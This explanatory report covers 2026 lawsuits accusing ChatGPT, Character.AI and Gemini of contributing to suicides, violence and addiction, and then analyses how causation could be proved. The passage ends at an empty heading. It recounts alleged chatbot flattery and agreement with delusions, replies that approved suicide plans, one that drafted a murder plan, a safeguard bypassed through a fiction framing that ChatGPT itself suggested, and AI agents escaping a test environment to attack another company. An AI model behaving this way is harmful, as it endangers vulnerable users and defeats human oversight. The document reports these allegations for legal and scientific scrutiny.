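# Chatbots accused of aiding violence, encouraging suicide and addicting minors, and the evidence needed to link a model to such harms

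## What are chatbot makers accused of?

On 1 June 2026 the state of Florida sued OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. In its *Complaint* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office alleged that OpenAI's false claims and careless release of ChatGPT led to mass shooters being "aided and abetted in deadly rampages", vulnerable people being "encouraged into suicide" and minors becoming "addicted to a tool that feigns human compassion".

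A chatbot is a program that replies in ordinary language to what a person types or says. An early suit, in 2024, concerned the death of a child who had used Character.AI, a service on which people converse with invented characters. At least twelve US states, one Canadian province, and dozens of families and survivors have since sued Character.AI or OpenAI over harm to users or to people whom users attacked. Most of these cases share a problem of proof. The harm came after a person had talked to a chatbot, often for months, but that order of events does not by itself show that the conversations led to it.

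### The acts behind the charges

Each of Florida's charges covers quite different acts, the plainest of which is giving information. According to the Florida Attorney General's Office, the man who killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025 had asked ChatGPT about his gun, busy times on campus and the news coverage a shooting would attract, and ChatGPT had answered. The office makes similar allegations about suicide and teenagers' drug use. OpenAI said of the Florida State case, as quoted in NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*, that ChatGPT gave "factual responses" anyone could have found on the public internet, and that it "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity".

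Encouragement is a more serious accusation, since it concerns a person's will to act and not just what he knew. It has the most support in the suicide cases, where Florida quotes replies that approve of a user's plan or admire how he expressed it. It has less support in the cases about violence. Florida accuses ChatGPT of aiding and abetting, but none of the replies it quotes from the Florida State conversations urges the gunman to attack. Survivors of the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, go further and accuse OpenAI of "substantial assistance and encouragement" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*).

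Other plaintiffs mainly complain that chatbots agreed with users' false beliefs. Allan Brooks, who had never finished high school, talked to ChatGPT about mathematics. In Florida's account, ChatGPT assured him over several weeks that he had broken modern cryptography and that a national security agency was probably watching him. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reviewed Brooks's chat logs and found that ChatGPT agreed with him in 86% of their exchanges and flattered him in 91%. Nobody died in that case, but in others the alleged delusions were about a particular person, whom the user then attacked or planned to attack. A suit described in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* alleges that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then drew up a plan for killing him.

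A fourth accusation is that chatbots kept answering when they should have refused or sent the user to a human being, or that companies had warning signs and told no one. British Columbia accuses OpenAI of failing to warn police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter's use of ChatGPT, as Blake (2026) reported in *B.C. Sues OpenAI Over Alleged Role in Deadly Tumbler Ridge School Shooting*. Harrison Dupré, drawing on the *Wall Street Journal*, adds that OpenAI had considered a warning months earlier but decided against it and closed the account, after which the shooter opened another. When the user is a child, the person to alert would usually be a parent, but Florida objects that OpenAI does not require a child's account to be linked to a parent's, and that even a linked parent gets alerts only in "limited situations".

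The addiction charge rests mostly on how chatbots are designed. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI made ChatGPT call itself "I", imitate emotion and suggest more topics so that people would stay longer, give the company more data and buy subscriptions. The phrase "feigns human compassion" refers to words of care from a system that nobody knows to feel anything. Oregon's Department of Justice similarly accuses OpenAI of "hooking kids into emotional dependence" (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI*). Emotional dependence here means relying on a chatbot for comfort and feeling distress when it is unavailable.

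These acts require different kinds of evidence. A plaintiff can use a complete chat log to establish whether a reply contained a dangerous fact or praised a plan, but needs internal documents and testimony to show why OpenAI built the product as it did or which employees knew of a threat.

### Training, sycophancy and memory

Several of the allegations, especially those about delusions and attachment, depend on how developers build chatbots. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that developers train on large amounts of text to produce replies. In the first stage of training, the program receives a passage with the next word hidden and assigns a probability to each possible word. A procedure then slightly adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the right word more probable. After enough repetitions, the model can continue almost any kind of text, including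 cruel or dangerous text, but it does not yet behave like an assistant.

Developers then train the model to imitate good answers that people have written to sample questions. Next, raters compare two or more replies to the same message and mark the one they prefer. A second program learns from many such choices to score any reply, with higher scores for the sort that raters tend to pick. Finally, the developers adjust the language model so that its replies earn higher scores. The Florida Attorney General's Office describes this process as "supervised learning and reinforced learning from human trainers".

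The score is the weak point because it measures what people liked, and people often like to hear that they are right. If raters favour agreeable replies over accurate ones even somewhat too often, training will push the model toward agreement in general, including with a user whose belief is false or whose plan is deadly. Researchers call the result sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter users at the expense of truth or the users' interests, and it can arise without anyone intending it.

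A very public case of this began on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of ChatGPT applauding foolish or alarming ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In a 29 April post quoted by Florida's Attorney General's Office, the company conceded that the model had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". It said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, the kind users give by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

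Florida treats sycophancy as a deliberate feature, "designed to manipulate users into deeper and deeper conversations". OpenAI's withdrawal of the update within days is some evidence against that, since a company that wanted the flattery had little reason to remove it, though OpenAI may have acted out of embarrassment. The episode does show that OpenAI could quickly make the same model more or less sycophantic, which bears on whether it could have offered a safer version. Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose parents brought one of the best-known suits, died two weeks before the update came out, so the update cannot account for his conversations. Florida has to show that GPT-4o was already too agreeable before then. As evidence of a broader pattern, Florida cites a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That figure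 is suggestive at most, because "yes" is the right answer to many questions.

A language model by itself retains nothing from one conversation to the next, but Florida alleges that in 2024 OpenAI introduced a memory feature, on by default, that saves details a user has mentioned and uses them in later conversations. A user who mentions a bereavement in March may get a reply in May that refers to it. Memory makes a chatbot more useful and more like a friend, but it can presumably also carry a delusion or a settled intention into conversations that would otherwise have started fresh. Storing what users said earlier will also make it harder for a company to argue that it had only isolated remarks to go on.

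### Two kinds of chatbot

Companies sell general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, for any task from cooking to computer code. They sell companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, as friends, partners or characters. The Illinois Attorney General's Office says in *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) that Character.AI's offerings include fictional and celebrity personas, children's cartoon characters, and characters that present themselves as psychologists, therapists and doctors. Kentucky alleges that some of the characters imitate figures from *Paw Patrol*, *Bluey* and *Sesame Street*, according to Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026).

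Customers come to companion chatbots for attachment, so a plaintiff hardly needs to prove that the maker aimed at it. Whether ChatGPT's maker did is in dispute. People also use general-purpose chatbots for company. Florida cites a survey by Common Sense Media, a child advocacy group, in which 72% of teenagers had used AI for companionship at least once. But the state doesn't always distinguish between the two kinds of chatbot. Its main evidence that teenagers show signs of addiction to "AI such as ChatGPT" is a Drexel University study of Reddit posts, whose title refers to companion chatbots. The finding may apply to a lonely teenager who talks to ChatGPT every night, but it applies less clearly to one who uses it for homework.

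### Who is suing whom

By 4 September 2026, OpenAI faced more than 50 suits over harm to users or people around them, by Harrison Dupré's count. The number is a poor guide to how often such harm occurs, because 37 of the suits arose from one event, the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Seven of those were filed in April and 30 shortly before the count. More suits followed in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists a proposed class action over the collection of children's data and four suits by private individuals in San Francisco. Tech Justice Law, which brought the four suits with other lawyers, says one concerns the death of a 15-year-old. The organisation had already filed a dozen others, many of which a California court process now handles together. Including the government suits and the North Carolina case, the total against OpenAI has passed 60.

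Google faces a wrongful death suit over a Florida man who became attached to Gemini. Families also sued Character.AI, which settled several of their cases in January 2026.

The governments' suits are less independent of one another than they appear. The eight states that sued on 14 October coordinated their filings and share lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found large identical passages in the complaints. The eight complaints are therefore not eight separate bodies of evidence. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said that no specific incident in the state had led to its suit, which seeks at least $2.035 billion, as reported in OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). Rayfield pointed instead to incidents across the country.

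California's suit, filed a day before Oregon's, is about cybersecurity and should not count toward the suits over suicide, violence and minors. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of letting experimental AI agents escape a test environment in July 2026 and attack the computers of another company, Hugging Face. The October complaints also mention this incident, alongside their claims about ChatGPT's users.

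| Date in 2026 | Plaintiff | Defendant | Main allegation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January | Kentucky | Character.AI's maker and its two founders | Marketed the service as safe for the young while exposing minors to sexual content and self-harm material | Bot Mutiny |
| May | Pennsylvania | Character.AI | Chatbots posed as doctors and offered medical advice | NPR |
| 1 June | Florida | OpenAI and Sam Altman | False claims of safety; violence, suicide and addiction among the results | Florida Attorney General's Office |
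| 21 September (announced) | British Columbia, suing in California | OpenAI | Failed to warn police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter | Blake |
| 14 October | Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska, West Virginia | OpenAI | Unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents; misuse of children's data | Bernard and Hendrix |
| 16 November | California | OpenAI | Tested AI agents without adequate safeguards | California Attorney General's Office |
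| 17 November | Oregon | OpenAI | Misrepresented ChatGPT as safe for children | OPB |

Character.AI has filed for bankruptcy. It planned to auction its platform on 1 December, along with the private chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts. More than 2.1 million of those accounts belong to users registered as minors, according to *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026). Forty attorneys general had asked the bankruptcy court in October for protections in any sale, citing safety and privacy concerns. Anyone studying the alleged harms would also want to examine conversations of this kind.

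### What the companies reply

OpenAI generally answers that it has built safeguards and keeps improving them. Safeguards here are the training, filters, age checks and alerts meant to prevent harmful replies or respond to danger. In its response to Florida, reported by NPR, the company listed a more protective version of ChatGPT for minors and users of uncertain age, a tool that predicts a user's age, and parental controls. It has called the suits over suicides and delusions "an incredibly heartbreaking situation" and says it has "zero tolerance" for the use of its tools in violence. After Oregon sued, a spokesperson told OPB that OpenAI wants policies "that apply to the entire AI industry and not just one company".

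Florida objects that the free version of ChatGPT has no age verification, and OpenAI replies that it predicts users' ages. Both can be true, because estimating someone's age from how they use the product does not verify it. Florida says OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, after Raine's death and the Florida State shooting, so a description of the current product is not relevant to those cases. It is more relevant to what a court should order now, but Oregon alleges that the recent "ChatGPT for Teens" still did not alert parents when a young user asked about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

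Google told NPR that its models generally do well in such conversations but are "not perfect", and that Gemini had referred the man in the Florida case to a crisis hotline many times. Character.AI points to its decision to bar people under 18 from chatting with its characters.

### Allegation, settlement and finding

An allegation is a statement that a party makes in a court filing and undertakes to prove. The Florida Attorney General's Office claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements. It alleges everything else "upon information and belief", meaning that it believes these things are true but did not witness them. Much of its account of particular deaths comes from newspapers and other plaintiffs' complaints, so a story that appears in five lawsuits may have originated in one.

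A settlement ends a suit by agreement. The defendant typically pays money or promises changes without admitting fault, and no court decides what happened. Character.AI's settlement with the families therefore left open whether its chatbots had contributed to any suicide. The size of a settlement does not resolve such a question either. Meta agreed to pay $18 billion over children's safety on social media, a deal that *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) gives as the background to the October suits. Such a sum reflects what a company would pay to avoid the risk of a trial, which depends only partly on the strength of the evidence.

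A finding is a judge or jury's decision on a disputed fact after both sides have had the chance to present evidence. In most civil cases, the plaintiff must show that the fact is more likely true than not. A judge who allows a suit to proceed has not made a finding. At that stage, the judge assumes the allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal wrong. Kentucky's suit is the oldest in the table. As of 7 December 2026, eleven months after the date on its complaint, Bot Mutiny knew of no court ruling on the state's allegations.

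## What does it mean to say that a chatbot caused a harm?

The two sides in one of these suits can agree on every message that the user and the chatbot exchanged and still disagree about whether the messages contributed to the death. Dawid, Musio and Murtas point out in *The Probability of Causation* (2017) that suits over medicines are often similar. Both sides accept that the patient took the drug and fell ill, but they dispute whether the drug caused the illness.

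Statisticians usually define that connection by a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened had the chatbot replied differently or had the person not used it. Dawid and colleagues say an exposure caused an outcome if both occurred and the outcome would not have occurred without the exposure. Nobody can observe the second condition, because the same person cannot both have the conversations and not have them. The imagined world should also differ from the real one as little as possible. The user has the same illness, the same family and the same access to a gun, and only the chatbot's part and its consequences change.

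### Contributing, hastening and failing to prevent

A cause in this sense need not be the sole cause, and suicides and killings probably always have more than one. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, describe causes as components of a set of conditions that together are enough to produce the outcome. Depression, a recent loss and months of agreeable replies from a chatbot could all be components of the same death. Dawid and colleagues consider a man with lung cancer who smoked for 20 years and lived beside a polluted road. Smoking and pollution may both have caused his cancer, so the probabilities that each did can add up to more than 100%. Similarly, a user's existing depression does not rule out a chatbot as a cause, unless the depression would have led to the same death anyway.

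An existing weakness can even make an outside influence more dangerous. Smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer by about 10 and asbestos by about 5, but the two together multiply it by 50 to 60, according to Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011), in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, a chapter of a manual for US judges. Whether depression and chatbots combine in this way is unknown. In the case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, clinicians concluded that the chatbot was one of several interacting factors in how the patient behaved and deteriorated, but not the primary cause of the psychosis.

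Hastening an event also counts as causing it. Höfler (2005) writes in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* that courts treat an exposure as a cause if the event would otherwise have happened later. It is hard to distinguish hastening a suicide from causing one that would otherwise never have happened, because a person who gets through a bad night may never be that close to suicide again.

Failing to prevent a death is the loosest of these relations. In an interview reported by Fortune (2025), Sam Altman estimated that about 15,000 people die by suicide each week and that perhaps 10% of them use ChatGPT, so some 1,500 a week may have talked to it and still killed themselves. "We probably didn't save their lives," he said. An omission can be a cause under the counterfactual definition, since a better reply might have led someone to get help. But the same is true of a friend who didn't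 call or a clinic with no free appointments, and choosing among them requires a view about who ought to have acted, which the definition doesn't provide. British Columbia's complaint that OpenAI did not warn the police depends on such a view and on a guess about what the police would have done.

### Compared with what?

Much of the disagreement over chatbots comes from people making different comparisons. Dawid and colleagues illustrate the problem with a woman who took two aspirins for a headache. She might instead have taken none, or three, or paracetamol, or gone to bed with a wet towel around her head. The claim that the aspirins cured her has no exact meaning until someone picks one of these alternatives to compare with what she did.

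The narrowest way to judge whether a chatbot caused a harm is to compare the reply it gave with a safer one at the same moment. This suits a complaint that a particular message praised a plan or supplied a dangerous fact, but it works less well when the harm built up slowly. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026) argues that users drift into delusion or suicidal crisis over days or weeks, and that the risk rarely appears at a single tipping point. In such a case, replacing one reply out of thousands might have changed nothing, although replacing all of them would have changed a great deal.

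Comparing one model with another covers all the replies in a conversation, which suits complaints about sycophancy or memory. But the other model may be just as bad. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (2026) reports that researchers tested 29 commercial chatbot agents and none met the criteria for an adequate response. If a competitor's chatbot would have given the user equally poor replies, this comparison shows no effect, but only because chatbots across the industry were inadequate.

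OpenAI's defence in the Florida State case is that the gunman could have found the same facts on the public internet. Comparing a chatbot with a web search is fair for plain information, though we would still need to know whether he would have searched and how long it would have taken him. The comparison has little bearing on encouragement, because an ordinary list of search results contains no praise for a user's plan and no reference to earlier conversations.

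The last comparison, between a chatbot and nothing, is the only one of the four that includes all the good a chatbot does. Stokel-Walker (2025), in *AI driven psychosis and suicide are on the rise*, asks what would happen if the chatbots were turned off, and notes that demand for mental health services in the UK has risen by 21% since 2016. Without a chatbot, some users would be on a waiting list, while others would talk to a parent.

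A chatbot can lead to fewer deaths than having no chatbot, but more than a safer version would. Suppose, using invented numbers, that of 1,000 people in distress, 10 would die with no chatbot, 8 with the chatbot as sold and 5 with a safer version. The company could truthfully say that its product saved two lives, and the families would also be right that a safer version would have prevented three of the deaths.

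### Can it happen, and did it happen here?

Epidemiologists, who study disease in populations, distinguish two meanings of "caused." General causation means that a kind of exposure can cause a kind of harm, and specific causation means that it did cause the harm to a particular person. Green and colleagues explain that epidemiology addresses general causation, and that an expert who has ruled out every other explanation for one patient's illness must still show that the remaining one can cause it.

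One general claim about chatbots is that long conversations with a sycophantic model can turn an odd belief into a delusion. A specific claim is that ChatGPT did this to Allan Brooks, whom it assured that he had broken modern cryptography. Neither claim automatically follows from the other. *Characterizing the spiral* (2026), a review of such cases, found none that had established a causal relationship. It leaves open whether AI triggered the delusions, amplified them or was merely incorporated into an existing illness.

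One way to test a general claim that chatbots cause harm is to compare people who use them with people who don't. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 20,847 people, about a tenth of whom used AI at least daily. Among the daily users, 32.0% had symptoms of at least moderate depression, compared with 25.9% of the rest. After adjustment for age, sex, income and similar traits, daily users had 1.29 times the odds of such symptoms.

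The difference might come from confounding, in which a third factor leads to both the chatbot use and the harm, rather than from AI making people depressed. For example, a man who has just lost his job may have more time to talk to a chatbot and more reason to be miserable, even if the chatbot has no effect on him. Perlis and colleagues could adjust for income but not for earlier psychiatric diagnoses, and they say that they cannot exclude this kind of confounding.

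Another possibility is reverse causation, in which the harm or its early signs lead to the chatbot use. Perlis and colleagues, who surveyed people only once, say their results fit depression driving AI use just as well as the opposite. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, which followed Chinese adolescents over time, gives some support to reverse causation. It found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. For psychosis, *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* raises the possibility that people who are becoming ill or lonely seek out AI companions.

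Reverse causation at the start does not rule out harm later. Loneliness may lead someone to use a chatbot, which may then make the loneliness worse, and a survey taken at one point in time cannot separate the two effects.

### Bradford Hill's considerations

Austin Bradford Hill was a British medical statistician whose work with Richard Doll helped to show that smoking causes lung cancer. In *The environment and disease* (1965), he wrote that the decisive question was whether changing one thing would change how often another happened. He offered nine considerations for judging whether an association is causal: strength, consistency, specificity, temporality, biological gradient, plausibility, coherence, experiment and analogy. They are not a checklist, and some are much more useful than others when applied to chatbots.

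Temporality, the requirement that the cause come first, is the easiest criterion to apply because chat logs are dated. The dates can show that the messages came before the death, but are less useful for showing that they came before the illness, which may have begun long before anyone noticed it. Plausibility is also easy to establish, since a model that training has pushed toward agreement could well reinforce a false belief or a wish to die. But plausibility is weak evidence, because it is equally plausible that a chatbot available late at night could keep someone alive by responding patiently.

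Strength, consistency and gradient need population data, but the survey by Perlis and colleagues and others like it measure mood, not suicide or violence. Men who smoked 10 to 20 cigarettes a day died of lung cancer at about ten times the rate of non-smokers, whereas an odds ratio of 1.29 is small enough for a modest confounder to produce. If there is a gradient, harm should rise with the dose. Compared with people who never used AI, daily users scored 1.08 points higher on a 27-point depression scale, and people who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher. The margins of error overlap, so these results neither support a gradient nor rule one out. Consistency is weaker evidence when the studies share a flaw. For example, ten one-off surveys could all find that heavy users are more depressed because depression leads people to use AI more.

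Researchers cannot ethically run experiments that expose people to replies they expect to be harmful, but they can randomly assign volunteers to use a chatbot less or to use a safer one.

Coherence concerns whether the finding fits what else is known. Lung cancer deaths among men rose after cigarette sales did, and one might look for a similar pattern in suicide rates. But the World Health Organization estimates in Our World in Data's *Suicide rate, 2000 to 2021* (2024) end the year before ChatGPT was released. Later figures will also be hard to interpret, because suicide rates changed substantially before such chatbots existed. Between 2000 and 2021, the rate rose by 22% in North America and fell by 46% in Europe, and changes of that size could easily hide a small effect.

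Specificity and analogy matter little here. The suits blame chatbots for suicide, murder, delusions and compulsive use, which is not at all specific. Cigarette makers used to object that smoking, too, was linked to many different diseases. Green and colleagues answer that smoke contains many harmful agents, and a chatbot also combines several exposures in one product. As for analogy, Open Forum's *AI chatbots and mental health* mentions that a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design that led to a user's distress. That may encourage plaintiffs, but a verdict about social media is weak scientific evidence about chatbots.

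### How many users would die anyway

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. The World Health Organization's estimate of the world suicide rate, as published by Our World in Data, was 8.8 per 100,000 people in 2021, or about 9. If chatbots had no effect whatever, and if users were like everyone else, the expected number of suicides among them would be

1,200,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 108,000 a year.

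That is roughly 2,000 a week, all among people who had used the product within days of their deaths. If only one in a hundred of them had written to it about suicide, more than 1,000 deaths a year would follow such a conversation even if the chatbot had no effect. Neither the number of deaths among users nor the fact that a death came soon after a chat therefore proves that the chatbot contributed. The same caution applies to collections of news stories. Open Forum describes a review of 71 articles about 36 mental health crises, in which journalists often blamed the AI on limited evidence. Those cases could be a small sample of a large problem, or coincidences that reporters happened to hear about.

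The figure of 108,000 is only rough. Suicide rates in 2021 ranged from 6.6 per 100,000 in South America to 11.1 in Europe, which would give about 79,000 to 133,000 deaths, depending on where the users live. The rate is also age-standardised, meaning it is calculated for a standard mix of ages, and ChatGPT's users have a different mix. Children die by suicide much less often than adults. Men do so more often than women in most countries, and in the survey by Perlis and colleagues 61% of daily AI users were men. Those users were also richer and better educated than other people. It is unclear whether these differences together would raise or lower the total, but only an enormous correction would bring it down to a few hundred.

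None of this shows that chatbots are harmless. If they raised or lowered the risk by 5%, there would be 5,400 more or fewer deaths a year. Either change would be smaller than the uncertainty that comes from not knowing exactly where the users live.

### From relative risk to a single case

Better data might one day give a relative risk (RR), the rate of harm among people exposed to something divided by the rate among similar people who were not. Lawyers would then want to turn it into a probability about one person. The standard derivation is short. Suppose that 10 of every 100,000 unexposed people die in a year, and that the exposure truly raises the risk by half, so that RR is 1.5. Among 100,000 exposed people there will be 15 deaths, of which 10 would have happened anyway and 5 are extra. Pick one of the 15 at random, and the chance that it is an extra death is 5 in 15, or a third. In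 general, if the unexposed rate is *r*, the exposed rate is RR × *r* and the excess is (RR − 1) × *r*. Dividing the excess by the exposed rate gives the probability of causation (PC):

PC = (RR − 1) / RR

| Relative risk | Deaths per 100,000 unexposed | Deaths per 100,000 exposed | Extra deaths | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 10 | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| 1.5 | 10 | 15 | 5 | 33% |
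| 2 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 50% |

The formula gives more than 50%, the usual civil standard of proof, only when the relative risk is above 2, which is why some courts ask for a doubled risk. In a 1982 case over a swine flu vaccine, quoted in Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*, a court held that a relative risk above 2 was enough to meet the plaintiff's burden of proof on causation. Green and colleagues say other courts treat 2 as a starting point. In the survey by Perlis and colleagues, the crude ratio of 32.0% to 25.9% is 1.24, far below 2. The formula then gives 19%, even on the generous assumption that AI use caused the whole difference.

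The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins objected that the formula can understate causation because it counts extra deaths but misses hastened ones. In the earlier example, 10 of the 15 people who died in the exposed group would have died that year anyway. If the exposure made 4 of those 10 die months earlier, the year's total would still be 15 and the formula would still give a third, but the exposure would have contributed to 9 of the 15 deaths, or 60%. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* gives a starker example with two pairs of twins, in which one twin from each pair is exposed. In one pair, the exposed twin dies earlier because of the exposure and the unexposed twin dies later in the study. The other pair survive. Each group has one death in two people, so the relative risk is 1 and the formula gives zero, although exposure hastened the only death in the exposed group.

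Schachtman Law, a legal blog that defends the doubling rule, replies that such objections are "potentially true, but the burden remains on the proponent". That is a reasonable answer when hastening is only a possibility. It seems to be more than that with suicide, because a chatbot that influences someone already in crisis would presumably do much of its harm by affecting when the person acts, as well as whether they do.

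The formula can also come out too low when an exposure harms some people and protects others, and this problem may matter more for chatbots. If a chatbot caused 4 deaths per 100,000 users and prevented 4, the total would stay at 10 and the relative risk at 1, yet the chatbot would have caused 4 of the 10 deaths that occurred. Dawid and colleagues therefore treat (RR − 1)/RR as a lower bound on the probability of causation. For an outcome as rare as suicide, their upper bound is 100%, so with a relative risk of 1.5 a court can conclude only that the probability is between 33% and 100%. A relative risk below 2 fails to show that causation is likely, but it is not evidence that causation is unlikely.

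An average relative risk can also combine very different risks for different people. Green and colleagues quote an example in which a relative risk of 1.5 combines a fivefold risk in a tenth of the population with a 1.1-fold risk in the rest. The formula gives 80% for someone in the vulnerable tenth and 9% for anyone else. A plaintiff can also raise the probability by ruling out other causes. If genes account for half the ordinary cases of a disease and the plaintiff lacks those genes, a relative risk above 1.5 may be enough. Plaintiffs in seven suits filed against OpenAI in 2025 try something similar, alleging harm even to people with no earlier mental health problems, Fortune reported. But "no earlier problems" often means only that none had been diagnosed.

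### What a chat record can add

A plaintiff can sometimes prove causation without these statistics. Green and colleagues note that courts may not require scientific evidence of causation when the mechanism is well understood or the effect closely follows the cause, as is common with physical injuries. Höfler makes the same exception when investigators find a bullet in a body and match it to a gun, and adds that an autopsy can check the remote chance that the victim's heart had failed just before the bullet struck.

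A chat record can come close to showing that a chatbot caused a harm. Suppose a user writes that he means to tell his mother that night, the chatbot advises against it, he replies that he will keep quiet, and he dies before morning. The log would show what he intended, what changed his mind and how soon the death followed, which no survey could do. A log can also weaken a plaintiff's case if it shows that the user arrived with a finished plan or dismissed repeated referrals to a crisis line. It may also show who introduced an idea. Researchers who analysed nearly 400,000 messages from 19 people found that the user and the chatbot both fed the delusion, with the chatbot acting as a "flywheel" that kept it going, according to Tech Policy Press' *We need to know more about how AI is affecting mental health*.

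Few real logs will be as clear as the imagined one, and even that log doesn't show whether the user had quarrelled with someone at dinner or been drinking whisky. People do not always tell a chatbot the truth, and someone who writes that a reply persuaded him may have made up his mind days earlier. Most importantly, the log contains only the conversation that took place. Deciding what the user would have done after a safer reply requires a judgement about his character and state of mind. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) observes that decisions about legal causation often rest on common sense, and a jury will probably use it here. Jurors who rely on common sense are prone to hindsight. A reply may look deadly in the log of someone who died, even though thousands of other people may have read something similar and come to no harm, and their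 logs are not usually presented in court.

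## What do the chat records show in the suicide cases?

The public knows these chats mainly through complaints, in which a family's lawyers choose the passages to quote. The first eight suits that lawyers asked a California court to coordinate involved five deaths, of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, according to the lawyers' memorandum, published with San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026). The cases below add deaths at 14, 15 and 24. Four of the eight people who died were adults, whom parental controls and age checks would not have protected.

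### Sewell Setzer

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died in February 2024 after about ten months of using Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. She says he talked mostly to a character based on a queen from *Game of Thrones*, withdrew from his family, gave up basketball and began seeing a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. These problems appeared after he started using the service, which supports her case, although they may have begun earlier.

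The chatbot's replies about suicide were inconsistent. When Setzer wrote that he thought about killing himself, the character told him not to talk like that. In another exchange, Garcia alleges, he doubted whether a plan would work and it replied that this was no reason not to go through with it. In their last conversation, he asked what would happen if he came home to the character right away, and it urged him to. He died moments later. The log shows what was said and when, but "home" could refer to their role-play or to death, and a program that continues a romance may produce the same reply in either case.

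Character.AI said it was heartbroken and had recently added a pop-up that refers users who mention self-harm to a crisis line. It settled with the family in January 2026.

### Adam Raine

Adam Raine started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, for geometry, chemistry and Spanish, according to the *First Amended Complaint* by Edelson PC, the law firm representing his parents. They filed it in October 2025 (MLex, *OpenAI, Altman face amended California complaint over suicide*, 2025). By March 2025, the firm alleges, the 16-year-old spent an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT, often past two in the morning, and two thirds of his conversations touched on mental health.

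In December he had told ChatGPT that it was calming to know he could kill himself. ChatGPT answered that many anxious people find comfort in imagining an "escape hatch". On 10 March he asked whether it considered him suicidal. It said he was describing suicidal ideation, and that the part of him that hesitated was worth listening to. Between 22 March and 4 April he told it about four suicide attempts, and the conversation continued each time. After the third, ChatGPT warned him that he could be in mortal danger. After the fourth, it gave first-aid advice and suggested he see someone about the injuries.

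Edelson PC alleges that in April ChatGPT told Adam that he did not owe his parents his survival and offered to help him write them a letter. Early on 11 April he sent a photograph of his preparations and asked a practical question about them. ChatGPT answered it and, when he made his purpose plain, replied that it knew what he was asking. His mother found his body a few hours later. One of ChatGPT's last replies mentions 1 August, nearly four months away, as the date he had given for his death. Whether the conversations hastened his death depends partly on why he did not wait, which the quoted passages do not explain.

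OpenAI answered the suit on 25 November 2025. As quoted by Insurance Journal (2025), the company called the death a tragedy but said a "full reading of his chat history" showed that ChatGPT had not caused it. OpenAI said ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis services and to trusted people more than 100 times. According to the company, he told ChatGPT that his recurring suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it, and that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help. OpenAI also said that Adam had reported worse suicidal thoughts on a new antidepressant and had found detailed information about suicide elsewhere, including from another AI service.

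The two sides hardly disagree about Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts. Edelson PC itself quotes him telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. That history makes it more likely that he would have been in danger without ChatGPT, but he had lived with such thoughts for about five years, so it does not explain why he died in April 2025. The antidepressant could be part of the explanation. His medical records and the full chat log could help to judge that by showing when he started taking it and whether his messages changed afterwards.

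OpenAI also argued that Adam had broken its terms of use. Gizmodo reported that those terms required him to have a parent's permission to use ChatGPT and barred him from using it for suicide or self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. According to heise online's *OpenAI*, the company also said its help pages warn users not to rely on what ChatGPT tells them. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act".

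The chats are relevant to the charge that Adam bypassed ChatGPT's safeguards. Edelson PC alleges that in March, ChatGPT told him it could help with questions about suicide if he was asking for a piece of writing. It resisted his next question and offered crisis resources, but gave him the information after he said he was building a character. If the full log confirms that order, Adam did bypass a safeguard, but in a way ChatGPT had just suggested. The rule on parental permission does little to explain his death either, since Edelson PC says ChatGPT's memory had recorded that he was 16.

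### Counting the warnings

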